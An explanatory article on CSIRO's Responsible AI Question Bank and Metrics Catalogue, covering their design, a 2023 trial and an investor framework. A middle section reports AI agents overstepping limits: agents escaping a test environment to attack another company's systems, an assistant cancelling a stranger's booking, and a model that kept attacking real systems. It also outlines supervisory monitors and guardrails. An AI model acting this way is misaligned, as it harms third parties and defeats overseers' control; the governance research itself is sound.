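# Liming Zhu's responsible AI question bank and metrics catalogue

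## What are these two tools, and what problem were they made to solve?

The Responsible AI Question Bank and the Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue are two tools for checking how an organisation builds and uses artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote both. The question bank holds 245 questions about the risks of an AI system, from broad ones for executives to detailed ones for engineers. The metrics catalogue covers only accountability. It lists eleven practices, such as auditing, and the evidence each should produce.

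CSIRO's page on the bank, *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment*, lists AI practitioners, researchers and policymakers as its users. Businesses are another audience. In March 2024, CSIRO and the company Red Marble AI were testing prototypes of both tools with businesses, according to CSIRO's *Helping businesses manage responsible AI* (2024). The same year, CSIRO and the fund manager Alphinity used the two tools to develop a guide that helps investors judge how companies handle AI.

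Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI so that it benefits people and society while keeping its risks low. Other writers call it "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI", and Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) treat these terms as names for much the same aim in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* that responsible AI covers both law, which sets the minimum standard of behaviour, and ethics, which sets the maximum.

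### Who made them

Liming Zhu co-authored both tools but is not the lead author of either. Sung Une Lee is the first author of *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), and Zhu is sixth of eight. Boming Xia is the first author of the metrics catalogue, and Zhu is third of six.

Zhu's field is software engineering. His CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Liming Zhu*, describes him as a research director at the agency and a former head of Data61, its digital and AI arm. He has contributed to AI standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and to work on AI risk at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He also represented Australia on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on AI's abilities and dangers, according to the Australian Government's page on the 2026 edition.

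### Eight principles and the gap beneath them

Both tools start from a document that is easy to agree with. The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) sets out eight voluntary principles:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: an AI system should do people, society and the environment some good.
- Human-centred values: it should be compatible with human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
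- Fairness: it should be open to everyone and should not lead to unfair discrimination.
- Privacy protection and security: personal data should stay private and safe.
- Reliability and safety: it should work dependably for its intended purpose.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when they are dealing with AI, and when it significantly affects them.
- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
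- Accountability: the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and should answer for its results, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The question bank uses these eight principles as its top-level headings. In *QB4AIRA*, the paper on the first version of the bank, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) explain that they chose the Australian list because it closely matches similar lists elsewhere. In October 2025 the Australian government published *Guidance for AI Adoption*, developed with help from CSIRO, which gives industry six practices in place of the eight principles and an earlier set of ten guardrails. The government's announcement describes the new guidance as still aligned with the principles, so the bank's headings are not obsolete, though they no longer match the latest official wording.

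Agreeing with ethical AI principles is much more common than putting them into practice. The law firm Maddocks cites a 2025 survey, the Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put responsible practices in place.

Zhu and his co-authors had offered an explanation for this gap three years earlier, in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). They argued that principles are too general to build from, and that technical research had focused mostly on algorithms and so addressed only the few principles that can be treated mathematically. Much of what goes wrong, they argued, arises in the wider system, which includes the software around the model and the way people develop and run it. A better algorithm doesn't make an automated decision contestable, for example, because someone who wants to challenge the decision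 needs a record of how it was made and a member of staff with the power to reverse it.

In their roadmap paper of the same year, they therefore called for work on the development process, the design of the system itself, and governance at several levels. Zhu made the case again in his keynote "Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI" at the 2023 International Conference on Software Engineering. The abstract, on the CHASE (2023) conference website, describes responsible AI as still elusive despite a "plethora" of principles and risk frameworks.

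### What the team found in sixteen existing frameworks

Many risk frameworks already existed, so Xia and colleagues reviewed them. A risk framework is a published method for finding and reducing the harm that an AI system might cause. In November 2022 the team searched academic databases for papers and Google for frameworks from governments, companies and non-profit bodies. They dropped the academic papers because they wanted methods that people were using. To weed out the vaguer frameworks, one author scored each candidate 1 if it was concrete, 0.5 if relatively concrete and 0 if not, and two others reviewed the scores. Sixteen frameworks remained, ten of them new or revised in 2022.

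One of the four main faults the team found was narrow scope. Eleven of the sixteen frameworks named the principles behind them, and all eleven covered wellbeing and human-centred values, but only five covered contestability. This count is a little harsh because it partly measures whether frameworks name their principles. A framework that names none may still include relevant questions, as the team acknowledges about Canada's.

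The frameworks also covered few kinds of people. Only three covered buyers of AI systems. Ten specified their audience or the people whose work they examined, and nine of those ten left out roles such as software architects and interface designers, whose decisions shape how a system affects its users.

The frameworks took little account of context. Most were meant for any sector, and nearly all could be used in different countries, some with adjustments, but they lacked advice on how to make those adjustments. A hospital and a bank would get much the same questions and have to work out for themselves which ones mattered.

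The last fault, reliance on the assessor's opinion, is the hardest to fix. Thirteen of the sixteen frameworks set out steps to follow, and all thirteen used some form of questionnaire. Two of these, from the EU and Canada, were online tools that calculated results automatically, but from answers that somebody had typed in. A biased or badly informed assessor will get a result that looks precise but is wrong. Xia and colleagues concluded that risk assessment needed objective tools and techniques as well as questions.

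They also had smaller complaints about the frameworks. Only five explained what to do about a risk once an assessor had found it. Only two mentioned what the study calls mitigation risk, the danger that remains after a fix or that the fix creates, and the New South Wales framework did so with little more than a question about "residual risks". Many listed their questions without showing which depended on which, so an assessor might work through a dozen that an earlier answer had made unnecessary.

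The findings rest on a small sample of sixteen documents, all of them public, and the team admits that what counts as "concrete" is a matter of judgement. One of the sixteen, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still a second draft, dated August 2022. But the team had already excluded the vaguest candidates, so the faults it found are in the documents it considered better.

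The study proposed that a good framework should be "concrete and connected". How concrete a question needs to be depends on who uses it, since one that satisfies a board of directors may be useless to the programmer who has to act on it. Each general question should therefore be connected to more specific questions and techniques, so that there is something to back up the board's "yes". The study ended by announcing that the team was building a question bank.

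### From the study to the tools

Lee and colleagues built the question bank from five of the sixteen frameworks. They wanted frameworks that were known worldwide, contained risk questions, and together represented different regions and a leading company.

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives general recommendations under four headings: map, measure, manage and govern.
- The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), by an expert group of the European Commission, is an online self-assessment in which the questions can change with earlier answers.
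- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a government questionnaire that turns answers into scores and an overall level of impact.
- The New South Wales AI Assurance Framework, from the state's government, was the first of its kind in Australia.
- Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment has a team describe its system, the intended uses, and the benefits and harms to the people involved.

Question banks for AI existed before this one. Lee and colleagues objected that an earlier bank, by Liao and others, dealt only with transparency and explainability. They found that the US Department of Energy's risk playbook gave extensive advice but was poorly connected to other standards. They claimed to add breadth and links between sources. That claim is fair, but their bank still relies on opinion because it is a questionnaire, and the quality of its answers depends on the people who give them.

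The metrics catalogue partly addresses that difficulty because it focuses on what an organisation does and what documents it can show. In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that existing frameworks lacked detailed guidance, above all on accountability, and that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) had made this gap more serious. They compiled their list from academic papers and grey literature, meaning material published outside academic journals. Their published catalogue covers one of the eight principles, but in March 2024 CSIRO described a more ambitious catalogue, still in progress, that would "quantify and score AI risk" in line with all eight.

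The mapping study of sixteen frameworks came out in January 2023, and the first question bank, with 293 questions, in May 2023. The metrics catalogue followed in November 2023, and in April 2024 *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* was a candidate for a distinguished paper award at CAIN, a conference on AI engineering. The full question bank paper appeared in August 2024 and was revised in January 2025. In May 2025 the magazine *IEEE Software* published *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2025). Although this is the most recent publication, its summary describes the older design, with five sources. The full paper is the better reference for the current bank, which has seven sources.

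Not everyone thinks a shortage of tools was the problem. RAIUK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025), from a British research programme on responsible AI, points out that the OECD's catalogue lists more than a thousand tools for trustworthy AI, and finds little evidence that any of them are widely used. The CSIRO team could reply that their question bank responds to this excess by merging existing questions, but it also adds another tool to the total. The investor guide shows that the two tools have been used, though CSIRO co-wrote that too.

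### Zhu on checklists and on agents

Zhu has warned that tools of this kind can fail. In *Connecting principles and practice*, written for executives, Zhu (2023) said that checklists can give "a false sense of progress" and work only when rigorous, standardised practices support each item. He also argued that AI deserves more care than other technology because it is hard to explain, acts with some independence and operates at scale. For example, if clerks send 10,000 debt-collection letters a year and get 2% of them wrong, they make 200 mistaken demands. An automated system that errs half as often but sends a million letters makes 10,000.

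Zhu wrote about that independence in an article published on 17 August 2026, *The decades-old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality*. Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend, not just what they literally asked for. Zhu writes about agents, which are systems that receive a goal and work out how to reach it themselves. In one of his cases, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked another company's systems, because they had inferred that the answers might be there. In another, an Australian asked an AI assistant to move them up the waiting list for a gym class, and the assistant cancelled a stranger's booking.

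Zhu grants that adding rules, such as bans on attacking other companies or cancelling other people's bookings, may help. But he argues that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find, and that even a clear rule doesn't help if the agent misjudges when it applies. He cites a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a model was told it was in a simulation but had access to real systems. The model noticed evidence that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that this could still be part of the exercise, and kept attacking.

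Zhu's remedy starts with a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for a supervisory AI that has no goals of its own and estimates what a proposed action would lead to. A bad plan is much easier to recognise than to foresee. For example, anyone can see what is wrong with "cancel somebody else's booking" once it is written down. This check depends on the agent then following the plan it presented. Because the supervisor can also be wrong, Zhu would combine it with software rules, security controls, monitoring, actions that people can undo, and human approval for critical steps, and compare the evidence from these different sources. He adds that organisations and countries may need to govern the supervisory systems themselves instead of leaving them to an overseas provider. CSIRO is working with the Australian AI Safety Institute on one part of this approach. So far it is a design, and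 the article reports no trials.

Zhu does not mention the question bank in the article, but his argument about rules applies to it. A question about a particular failure can reveal only a failure that someone anticipated, and no list in 2023 was likely to include one about gym waiting lists. This problem is smaller for other questions in the 2023 bank, such as whether a system keeps a log of what it does and whether an outsider can audit it, because the answers matter however an agent carries out its task.

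## How does the question bank work, and what did its first trial find?

Lee and colleagues extracted 382 questions from their five source frameworks, then deleted duplicates, merged overlapping questions and reworded others, which left 293. The team later added questions from the EU AI Act and ISO, but the current version, from January 2025, is down to 245 questions in 26 categories and 65 sub-categories.

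The five frameworks contributed very unequally. In an early draft of the 2023 paper, where the totals are slightly lower, Lee and colleagues collected 367 questions: 111 from the EU's list, 82 from New South Wales, 80 from Microsoft, 66 from Canada and 28 from NIST. Merging reduced these to 291, a cut of less than a quarter, which is surprisingly little for five documents about much the same principles. The team may have merged cautiously at first, and the later cut to 245 suggests that some repetition remained.

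### Counting questions per principle

The revision changed the balance between the principles as well as the total.

| Principle | 2023 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 71 | 14 |
| Accountability | 36 | 57 |
| Contestability | 4 | 4 |
| The other five principles together | 182 | 170 |
| Total | 293 | 245 |

In the early draft, those other five were reliability and safety (48 questions), privacy and security (46), fairness (38), transparency and explainability (30), and human-centred values (19).

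Between 2023 and 2025, wellbeing went from the largest heading, with about a quarter of the questions, to one of the smaller ones, with about 6%. The number of questions under a heading depends on how finely the original frameworks divided the subject and on what the team merged, dropped or filed elsewhere, so it is a poor measure of the subject's importance. Many questions could also fit under more than one principle. For example, a question about who monitors a system's effect on the environment concerns both wellbeing and accountability.

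In 2023, Lee and colleagues drew a map of the bank's themes in which each sub-theme was a circle labelled with its number of questions. The circle's line was thicker if more of the five frameworks covered the sub-theme. They at first suggested that themes with many questions or thick circles might need more attention. This is partly right, since a question that five expert bodies all ask, such as whether users can understand a system's output, is probably important. But a topic with few questions or a thin circle may also be important, because the frameworks may have overlooked it.

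Contestability is the clearest example. Its four questions came from only two of the five frameworks, so the bank has the same gap that the team's review had found in the sixteen frameworks. An organisation that divided its assessment time in proportion to the number of questions would spend less than 2% of it on whether people can challenge a decision that affects them, which would be too little for a system that ranks welfare claims.

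### What is attached to each question

Each question in the bank is labelled with one principle, a category within that principle and often a sub-category. In 2023, for example, the privacy protection and security principle had four categories: access control, data quality and integrity, data protection, and privacy protection. Another label gives the stage of the system's life at which the question applies, from planning and design to deployment and monitoring. CSIRO links to an interactive version of the bank where users can filter the questions by stage, risk category or evaluation method.

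The 2023 design also records where each question came from. The team gave every original question an internal number and every refined question a global one, and linked the refined questions to their source frameworks. Readers who doubt the wording of a merged question can therefore check the original. The global numbers give outside users and other software a fixed way to refer to a question.

The remaining label is the level, from 1 to 3. Lee and colleagues wrote level 1 questions for executives and board members, level 2 for senior managers who oversee AI projects, and level 3 for developers and other practitioners. They set the level by both importance and specificity, which is slightly awkward because a very specific question can also be very important. For example, whether anyone has tested a medical model on patients from a second hospital may well be the most important question to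 ask about that model.

The levels also determine the order of an assessment. The team arranged the questions as a decision tree, with the principle at the top, its categories below it, and a level 1 question at the start of each category. An assessor asks the first category's level 1 question, then either continues to the more detailed questions in that category or moves to the next category. The 2023 version had 31 categories, so the quickest route through the whole tree was about 31 questions, roughly a tenth of the bank.

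### One example from the boardroom to the developer

The team's example concerns interpretability, or how easily a person can follow the way a model reaches its results. At level 1, an executive answers a question about the outcome alone: "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?" At level 2, a manager must say whether the team designed for interpretability from the start. At level 3, a developer must say whether the team looked into simpler models and tried to use the simplest and most interpretable one that would do the job.

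Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and its chief risk officer answers "yes" to the first question because every refused customer gets a letter with reasons. The manager says that interpretability was in the project plan. The developer admits that the team chose a large, opaque model in the first week and never tried a simpler one, and that separate software writes the reasons in the letters. It takes all three answers to see that the officer's "yes", though sincere, should not be relied on until someone has checked whether those reasons match what the model actually did.

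A "no" is harder to follow through the tree than a "yes", because in the current version's diagrams Lee and colleagues mark follow-up questions "if yes" and set out no separate path for "no". This works for some questions. If a system handles no personal data, the assessor doesn't need to ask how the team protects it. But if a manager says that nobody thought about interpretability at the start, that answer is itself a finding. The assessor should presumably record a risk and ask what the team did instead, but the tree doesn't prompt either step. It is therefore better at testing a confident claim than at exploring an admitted weakness. Marking each question to show whether "no" means "not applicable" or "problem" would fix this fairly easily.

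### Eight projects in early 2023

The team tried the bank on eight of CSIRO's own research projects, all at an early stage. One was building a design tool for AI, and another used AI to discover drugs. The team interviewed people from the projects in two rounds and held the risk assessment sessions in January and February 2023, some months before publishing the bank. Each session lasted about 90 minutes and included a risk assessor, one or two observers and one to four people from the project.

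The assessors picked three to five questions for each principle, so each project faced between 24 and 40 of the bank's 293 questions, at most about 14%. They recorded the results in a risk register, a table with an entry for each risk, using a template the team had designed. Each entry had a number, a category, a title, a description, the causes of the risk and the related interview questions. The assessors then rated the risks on a three-by-three matrix. Such a matrix usually combines three grades of likelihood with three grades of harm, which separates the worst risks from the trivial ones but allows few finer distinctions.

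Accountability was rated the riskiest principle across the eight projects. The 2023 paper reports that the fourth and eighth projects had high risks in privacy, reliability and transparency, and that most of the eight had low risks in contestability. The best result came from the drug-discovery project, whose leader found an intellectual property risk that the project had overlooked.

Some of these findings may reflect the kind of project more than AI itself. A research team in its first months often hasn't decided who will be accountable for the finished system, so weak accountability is to be expected. A prototype that makes no decisions about the public also gives people little to contest. The low contestability scores are weak evidence for another reason: the bank had only four questions on the subject, so an assessor who needed three to five had almost no choice about which to ask.

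The participants said that the questions helped them identify risks, but that there were too many and some didn't apply to the stage their project had reached. A team that is still choosing its data, for example, can't say much about how it monitors a system in daily use. The participants recommended adding the stage of development to the bank's structure. The current version does this and also has fewer questions. The cut may help less than it seems to, because the participants found the list too long even after an assessor had chosen a few dozen questions for them, and someone still has to choose from a bank of 245.

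### How much the trial can support

The trial is reasonable evidence that people can use the questions in an interview, and that the interview can bring up something a project leader had missed. It is much weaker evidence that the bank is a good way to find risks, because the trial didn't compare it with any other method. The same assessors might have found the same intellectual-property problem if they had spent ninety minutes with Microsoft's template, or had just asked the drug-discovery leader "What could go wrong?" A fair test would have given similar projects to assessors with and without the bank and counted the serious risks each group found.

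The team also didn't check later whether the risks they had rated high led to harm, or whether harm came from risks they hadn't considered, so nobody knows how often the ratings were right. The assessors and the projects both belonged to the organisation that wrote the bank. Colleagues may speak more openly to each other than to an outside auditor, or judge each other's work more kindly. A company buying an AI system from a reluctant supplier is in a very different position.

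The ratings rested on judgement. Lee and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the bank lacked metrics and methods for scoring risks, which they considered critical for avoiding subjective decisions. They found the same problem in their second case study, a prototype chatbot called the Smart Risk Assessment Tool. It answered questions about AI risk using ChatGPT and a network of facts drawn from several hundred AI incidents, and it included a selection of the bank's questions. It was meant to choose questions to suit each user and then measure the risks it found. The bank could in principle help it choose questions, but provided no way to measure the risks.

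A later CSIRO project ran a larger test of a related tool. Data61 helped the New South Wales government redesign its AI assurance framework, one of the bank's five original sources. According to CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI*, the partners tested the new framework's logic on more than 2,400 uses of AI. Twenty of these were reference cases with known risk levels, drawn from real government systems, examples in the EU AI Act and recorded incidents. The logic consistently identified the high-risk cases, although CSIRO gives no error rates. This test does not show that the framework prevents harm either, but it does compare the framework's results with risk levels set beforehand. The question bank could be tested in a similar way.

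CSIRO found that long lists of risks and controls often overwhelm assessors, so the redesigned framework starts with 16 yes/no questions about the context and uses the answers to select from 349 more detailed ones. Software now makes most of the selections that an assessor made in the 2023 trial. The British Home Office's *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3* has 146 questions, of which 47 apply to every project, 95 are for high-risk systems and 4 are for generative AI, so a low-risk project can skip about two-thirds of them. The CSIRO bank's levels sort questions by who should answer them, which doesn't shorten the list in the same way for a small, harmless project.

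There is still little evidence from outside the team. The CSIRO page on the bank lists two papers, both by the people who made it, and names no outside user or evaluator. CSIRO has also used the format for a separate bank on diversity and inclusion. *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026) describes its 253 questions, which are grouped under human, data, process, system and governance. The paper behind it is by Rifat Ara Shams, Didar Zowghi and Muneera Bano, so it is not a new edition of the bank that Lee and Zhu worked on.

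### Thirteen questions for AI agents

All of the trial's projects came before the current wave of AI agents, the goal-driven systems that Zhu wrote about in August 2026. For these, Lee and colleagues provide 13 questions about five components that an agent should have:

- a risk assessor, which here means software that watches for risks, not a person with a questionnaire;
- a recorder, which logs what the agent does;
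- an explainer, which gives reasons for the agent's actions;
- a guardrail, which blocks inputs or actions that break set limits;
- a component registry, which lists the models, tools and other parts that make up the agent.

An agent may do the same job differently each time, and it may meet situations that nobody tested before launch. So a "yes" in a questionnaire completed beforehand can establish only that a component exists, not what the agent will do. How useful that information is varies considerably between components.

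The recorder is the most useful, as long as the agent can't edit or disable it, because its log also covers unforeseen actions. The registry is useful too, but it can go out of date, since an agent that can install software or call outside services may start using unlisted parts within days.

For the other three components, a "yes" answer is much less informative. A guardrail that stops an agent from sending money to an unknown account may do nothing when the agent changes the account details of a known supplier. Testing is needed to find out whether it catches the second case, and the result may change when the developer updates the model. The risk assessor can likewise misjudge an unfamiliar plan. An explainer, like the separate software in the loan example, may give a sensible explanation that doesn't match how the agent arrived at its action.

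The question bank's stages include deployment and monitoring, so an organisation could repeat the agent questions every month, or after each update, and ask for logs and test results along with the answers. It could then ask what a guardrail blocked last month and what got past it, rather than only whether one exists.

Another option is to ask about the agent's powers instead of its safeguards. In the New South Wales redesign, CSIRO focused on the conditions that make a system risky, such as how much it does without human approval, how sensitive its data is, and whether people can reverse the harm it causes. It deliberately avoided questions of the form "Have you used X safeguard?", partly to keep the framework adaptable. Questions about such conditions suit agents rather well. If an agent has access to a company's payment system, for example, its owner can say before launch whether it can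 make a payment without a person's approval, and up to what amount. If the payment system enforces that limit, the answer stays true however the agent tries to pay.

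## What does the metrics catalogue measure, and are its entries really measurements?

Few of the entries in the metrics catalogue are measurements in the ordinary sense. Most require a yes or no answer, and some, such as the laws it lists, require no answer. The CSIRO team knew this and tried to add numbers in the investor framework it wrote with Alphinity.

### Three parts and eleven practices

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* divides accountability into three parts. Responsibility is about who answers to whom. Auditability is about what they answer for, and it requires evidence that others can check. Redressability is about how the organisation repairs harm or compensates the people affected. If a hospital's AI system misses a tumour, somebody must be responsible for the decision to use the system, the records must show which version read the scan, and the patient needs a way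 to complain and get a remedy.

The team started from four obstacles to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in computing and Cooper and colleagues later revisited for machine learning. So many people contribute to a system that nobody is clearly at fault, its errors are hard to predict, people blame the computer, and firms claim ownership of the system while denying responsibility for its effects. Generative AI makes the first obstacle worse, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and another sell it as a service. The catalogue's entry on roles therefore covers buyers and service providers as well as developers.

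| Part | Sub-criterion | Process metric | Product metric (the evidence it should leave) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Oversight | Roles and responsibilities | Procedure manuals, contracts, job descriptions |
| | | AI governance committee | Policy document on the committee |
| | | Organisational AI risk tolerance | Policy document on acceptable risk |
| | Competence | Training in responsible AI | Certificates |
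| | | Capability assessment | Assessment reports |
| Auditability | Systematic oversight | Data provenance (where data came from and how it changed) | Records, version control |
| | | Model provenance | Records, version control |
| | | System provenance and logging | Records, automatic logs |
| | Compliance checking | Auditing | Audit reports, certificates, licences |
| Redressability | Redress by design | Incident reporting and response | Incident records, a way for users to report problems |
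| | | Built-in redundancy | Backup components |

Resource metrics are what an organisation uses to carry out these practices. They include laws such as the EU AI Act, voluntary standards, templates for documenting data and models, and software for tracking incidents. An auditor can work backwards through the three types of metric. If a company says it audits its models but has no audit report, the auditor has good reason to doubt the claim.

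The team borrowed its three types of metric from software engineering, where metrics are usually quantities, such as hours of work or faults per thousand lines of code. But in the catalogue, a "metric" may be a committee, a certificate or an Act of Parliament. The catalogue is useful, but it would be more accurate to call it a list of practices with the evidence for each.

Built-in redundancy is an odd fit for redress. The team's example is Tesla's Autopilot, which uses two chips that must agree on a decision. A second chip may prevent an accident, but it doesn't help someone the car has already hit. Without redundancy, redress has only one process metric, incident reporting. Neither entry directly checks whether injured people receive any compensation.

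### How the team compiled the list

On 26 September 2023 the team searched five academic databases for titles that mentioned both AI and accountability and got 221 results. It found another 33 papers in the proceedings of a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and selected 40 studies from these results. For non-academic material, it searched Google, which returned 146 results, and reviewed six well-known governance frameworks. It kept seven sources at first and reached 24 by following their references. One author then sorted the practices under the three parts of accountability, which the team had fixed in advance, and derived the five sub-criteria from the material. Three other authors reviewed the result.

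This is a respectable way to find out what people recommend, but it has some gaps. The academic search would have missed a paper on AI incident response without "accountability" in its title, and because the team started with three parts, it was unlikely to find a fourth. The larger limitation is that practices entered the catalogue because writers recommended them, without anyone having to show that organisations which follow them cause less harm. The team accepts that the metrics still need testing, and says it often had to infer the resource and product metrics because its sources only implied them.

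The team also compared its work with four other measurement projects as they stood in 2023. NIST's work on AI metrics and the OECD's catalogue concentrated on models, with measures such as accuracy and bias, and had none for accountability. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index looked at whole systems, but only generative ones, and it did not cover accountability. The most similar project was AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, which combined checks on an organisation's processes with technical tests. Accountability was one of its 12 principles, but it did not yet cover generative AI. The catalogue's novelty was therefore fairly narrow and lay in covering accountability for whole systems, including generative ones.

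Some of that comparison is out of date. Lee and colleagues note that NIST released a draft guide to the risks of generative AI in April 2024. The foundation behind AI Verify and a Singaporean government agency have also published a governance framework for generative AI. Both documents offer guidance rather than metrics, so they only partly fill the gap.

Independent researchers have since assembled a much larger collection. Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, gathered 791 measures from computing research, covering eleven ethical principles. The principles come from a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, who treat accountability as part of responsibility instead of listing it separately. The bigger difference from the CSIRO catalogue is that these are measures of an AI system, while most of the CSIRO entries concern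 the organisation around it, so a company could sensibly use both.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) links each measure it identifies to particular attributes of a system, and to the hazards and harms that might follow. The CSIRO catalogue has no such links. It gives general reasons for setting up a governance committee but doesn't specify which harm should become rarer once the committee exists, so it is hard to tell whether the committee works.

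### From a practice to a number: incident reporting

Incident reporting shows how a catalogue entry can become a number, and what can go wrong on the way. It starts with a channel that anyone affected can find and use, such as an online form or a hotline. Staff then assess each report, grade its severity, investigate, fix the problem and apply what they learned to the system's development. The resource they need is software for tracking incidents, and the product is a record of what happened, who responded, when and with what result.

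So far, an assessor can only check whether each of these exists. In the investor framework, the team turned the practice into a question about whether a company has a clear process for reporting serious AI incidents to outsiders such as regulators. The metric for this question is the number of incidents the company has reported to them.

A company that reports zero serious incidents may have had none, may have had several and told nobody, or may have no working channel for hearing about them. A company that reports twelve may be more dangerous than one that reports zero, or just more honest. If investors treat a low number as good, they give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

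The number is more informative alongside others. If a company logged 40 incidents internally, judged five serious and reported all five to the regulator, an investor learns something about its systems and its candour. The investor would also want to know how many AI systems the company runs and who decides what counts as serious.

Another accountability metric in the framework is the "number of AI risk metrics" a company has, which the investor uses to find out whether the company measures the risks of its AI. A company with ten useless metrics would score higher than one with two good ones.

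More carefully defined metrics can have problems too. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have paid more attention to using such metrics than to whether they are robust and reliable. Their guidelines draw on studies of fairness metrics for recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Those metrics at least have formulas, so a count of "incidents", which each company defines for itself, deserves more suspicion.

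### What a "yes" can hide

The main objection to both CSIRO tools is that, with yes/no answers, a company can get credit for having a process, however bad it is. Two insurers could each have an AI governance committee. One committee includes a lawyer, an engineer and a senior executive, meets every month and has stopped two launches. The other met once, to approve its terms of reference. Both insurers can answer "yes", and both can produce the policy document that the catalogue lists as evidence. A company that cares only about the answer will choose the second kind of committee because it is much cheaper to run.

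Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the question bank's reliance on yes/no questions risks "fostering a checkbox mentality", and the catalogue paper lists its own yes/no format as a limitation. The team says assessors should demand evidence for each answer and that metrics of quality should accompany the questions. They add that the answers to detailed questions together give a crude measure for the broader question above them.

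The catalogue lists "key considerations" under each practice, which provide some basis for judging quality. For example, a committee should include senior leaders and people from several disciplines. Audits should take place before launch, after launch and after an incident, and outsiders should do some of them. An assessor who asked about these points could tell the two insurers apart, but the points don't cover the most telling difference, which is that one insurer's committee has stopped something.

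### The investor framework as a test of the reply

The investor framework was the first serious test of the reply. Many investors already examine companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record alongside their finances, and the project aimed to add AI to what they examine. It ran from February 2023 until the framework's release in April 2024. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSIRO researchers and Alphinity's investors interviewed 28 listed companies in eight sectors.

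Of the companies invited, 34% declined, some because they had done little with AI and others because the subject was commercially sensitive. The 28 that took part were therefore probably better prepared than average. Even so, only 40% of them had an internal policy on responsible AI, and only 10% had published one. *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (Alphinity and CSIRO, 2024) also describes repeated cases of companies that had a responsible AI framework but little evidence of putting it into practice, a gap that a yes/no metric for having a framework would miss.

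The investor framework has three steps, which investors can use together or separately:

- **Use cases.** The investor looks up how the company uses AI among 27 common uses in nine sectors, such as credit scoring in finance. Each use gets a rating of high, medium or low importance, based on its regulatory risk, its environmental and social effects, and whether those effects could spread beyond one industry.
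- **Governance.** The investor checks ten yes/no indicators, such as whether a board member has technology experience and whether the company tracks AI incidents. A total of 0 to 3 is weak, 4 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 strong.
- **Deep dive.** The investor works through some or all of 42 questions, drawn mainly from the question bank and covering all eight of Australia's AI Ethics Principles. There are 43 metrics to go with them.

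The second step has the weakness that the project was meant to address. Its ten indicators count equally, so a company gets the same credit for having a director with a technology background as for having a system to track incidents. In the partners' worked example, a consumer company that doesn't track AI incidents or train its employees about AI still scores 5 out of 10, which counts as moderate governance.

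The deep dive is where the numbers come in. These are some of the metrics for the principles other than accountability:

| Principle | What the investor asks about | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Targets for environmental impact | Energy use, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Human-centred values | AI in the company's human rights strategy | Number of human rights risks and audits |
| Fairness | Protection against biased data | Diversity of the data by gender, place and so on |
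| Privacy and security | Protection against attacks | Number of AI-related security incidents |
| Reliability and safety | Independent evaluation of models | Rate of evaluation by independent experts |
| Transparency | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Percentage of interactions in which users are told |
| Contestability | Complaints process | Number of complaints, completion rate, time to resolve |

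The transparency metric is the best of these because it is a proportion and a higher figure is clearly better. The number of complaints has the same flaw as the number of incidents, because a company can keep it low by hiding the complaint form. Time to resolve a complaint is harder to misread, although a company could improve it by quickly rejecting every complaint. Some questions, including one on whether a company tests its AI for accessibility, have no metric.

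Lee and her co-authors single out six metrics as mandatory for high-risk AI systems, foundation models (large general-purpose models) or both. These are energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, waste, system performance, model size and training time. They come much closer to real measurements, with units or formulas, but none concerns accountability.

The scoring is a bigger problem than any single metric because it measures openness more than safety. An investor gives each deep-dive question 0 to 5 points according to how much the company discloses: 0 for no evidence, 1 for minimal information, 2 to 4 for a moderate amount and 5 for comprehensive disclosure. The metrics are only a reference point, and no rule converts a good or bad figure into points. A company that published a full account of 50 serious incidents could therefore get a 5, while a careful company that published nothing would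 get 0. Scoring this way makes some sense for investors who want more disclosure.

The investor then averages the points under each principle. An average of 4.5 or more suggests a rating of "strong", 3 to 4.5 "moderate", 1.5 to 3 "weak", and anything lower "unacceptable". A company that discloses everything on four questions and nothing about incidents on a fifth averages 4, which suggests "moderate". The investor can overrule the result, which helps in a case like this but makes the rating depend on the assessor's opinion again.

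The scale does improve on yes-or-no answers in one respect, because a company gets no credit for a claim without evidence. The second insurer could no longer earn full marks just by saying it had a committee.

### What users said, and what happened after a year

Alphinity's investors tried successive versions of the investor framework during nearly five months of weekly meetings. They and other workshop participants asked for plainer wording, an overall question for each principle and instructions on how to judge a company's answers. The team made all three changes, but Lee and colleagues say the question bank is so large that they have not yet extended the metrics and instructions to all of it. The reply to the yes/no objection therefore covers only the framework's 42 questions, not the full bank of 245.

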